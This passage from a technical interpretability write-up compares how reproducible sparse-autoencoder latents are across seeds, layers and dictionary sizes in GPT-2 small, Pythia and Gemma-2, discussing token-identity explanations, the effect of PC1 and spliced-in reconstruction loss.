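| Model | Layer | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
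| GPT-2 small | 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% | 8.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2 small | 7 | 8.0% | 44.7% | 5.1% | 43.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% | 4.0% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 4 | 13.6% | 42.1% | 4.9% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 7 | 6.2% | 51.3% | 46.8% | 31.6% |
| Pythia-160m | 10 | 6.4% | 46.1% | 11.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 4.2% | 65.3% | 2.1% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 1.3% | 56.3% | 2.4% | 48.2% |
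| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | 0.5% | 68.1% | 2.0% | 50.9% |

The paper reports that instability generally decreases with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, but not in some Pythia settings. The evidence is strongest for GPT-2. Across 21 SAEs trained at each layer, the stable share rises with depth and the unstable share falls. In Gemma-2's smaller dictionaries, the unstable share also falls with depth, but the stable share is lowest at the middle layer. With 65,536 latents, Gemma-2's unstable share barely changes with depth. Pythia-160m shows no consistent trend, even excluding an unexplained collapse at layer 7 in the widest dictionary.

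At GPT-2's layer 4, where stability is low, the unstable share falls from 21.9 to 8.8 percent as the dictionary grows. A larger dictionary would normally have more dead latents, so they probably don't explain the low stability.

A more likely explanation is that early layers mostly represent which token is present. A dictionary of 16,384 latents is too small to give each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens its own latent, so each run has to group tokens or leave some out, and runs may do this differently. A dictionary of 65,536 latents is large enough to give every token its own. This explanation would also fit the finding that unstable latents often respond to spelling, though that result comes from layer 7. One could test it by checking whether the unstable latents at layer 4 respond to different groups of tokens in each run.

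Stable latents in GPT-2 are also much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer's dictionary, at the same cosine cutoff of 0.7. One would expect this if many stable latents represent features that the residual stream carries forward unchanged.

A dominant PC1 doesn't explain the instability of early layers. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents and $k = 64$ on three layers of Pythia-1.4b:

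| Layer | PC1 share | Top 50 shared | Top 50 shared, bypass | All latents shared | All latents shared, bypass | Loss with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.8% | 14% | 68% | 30.0% | 23.0% | 3.25 |
| 12 | 93.0% | 8% | 92% | 63.2% | 62.4% | 3.23 |
| 23 | 11.1% | 96% | 92% | 64.6% | 63.7% | 3.67 |

Layers 3 and 12 have almost the same PC1 share, but the SAEs at layer 12 share twice as many of their latents. Removing PC1 doesn't narrow this gap. PC1 does determine how many of the most important latents recur. At layer 23, where PC1 doesn't dominate, nearly all of the top 50 latents recur even without bypass. These differences are very large, though smaller ones in this table mean little with only two seeds.

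The last column shows that splicing in a reproducible dictionary can still raise the model's loss considerably. The original model's loss is the same for every layer, so splicing in the SAE at layer 23 must raise the loss by 0.44 more than at layer 12. This may be partly because no later layers remain to compensate for errors at layer 23. Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs also had their highest losses at the last two layers.

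Training one dictionary on two layers at once doesn't avoid the PC1 problem. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders, which encode activations from two places together and reconstruct both, on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4b. Only about 3 percent of the top 50 latents recurred between seeds. After they removed PC1 from both layers, 93 percent did. (They ranked these latents by their contribution to reconstruction, not by their effect on the model's loss.)

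### Settings held fixed

A difference between two SAEs can only be put down to the layer if their L0, dictionary size and training are the same. The comparisons in this section differ in how well they meet that condition:

| Comparison | L0 | Dictionary size | Training length | SAEs per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delisle and Tan, Pythia-1.4b | Fixed at 64 | Fixed | Fixed | 2 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 at every layer | Fixed at 64 | Fixed | Fixed | 21 |
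| Gerasimov and colleagues, three models | Fixed by $k$ | Fixed within each column | Fixed | Not stated |
| Bloom, GPT-2 | 12 to 71 | Fixed | Fixed | 1 |
| Public collection, Pythia-70m residual stream | 54 to 108 | Fixed | Fixed | 1 |

Having only one SAE per layer is less of a problem for EV than for the other measures. Li's eight runs at layer 3 of Pythia-70m had almost identical FVUs, so gaps of several points between layers are unlikely to come from the seed. The varying L0 is a more serious problem for the two older sets. Heap and colleagues avoided it by training TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ at every layer of Pythia-70m. Computing PC1's share and content FVU for similar SAEs would fill the main gap in the evidence for this model.
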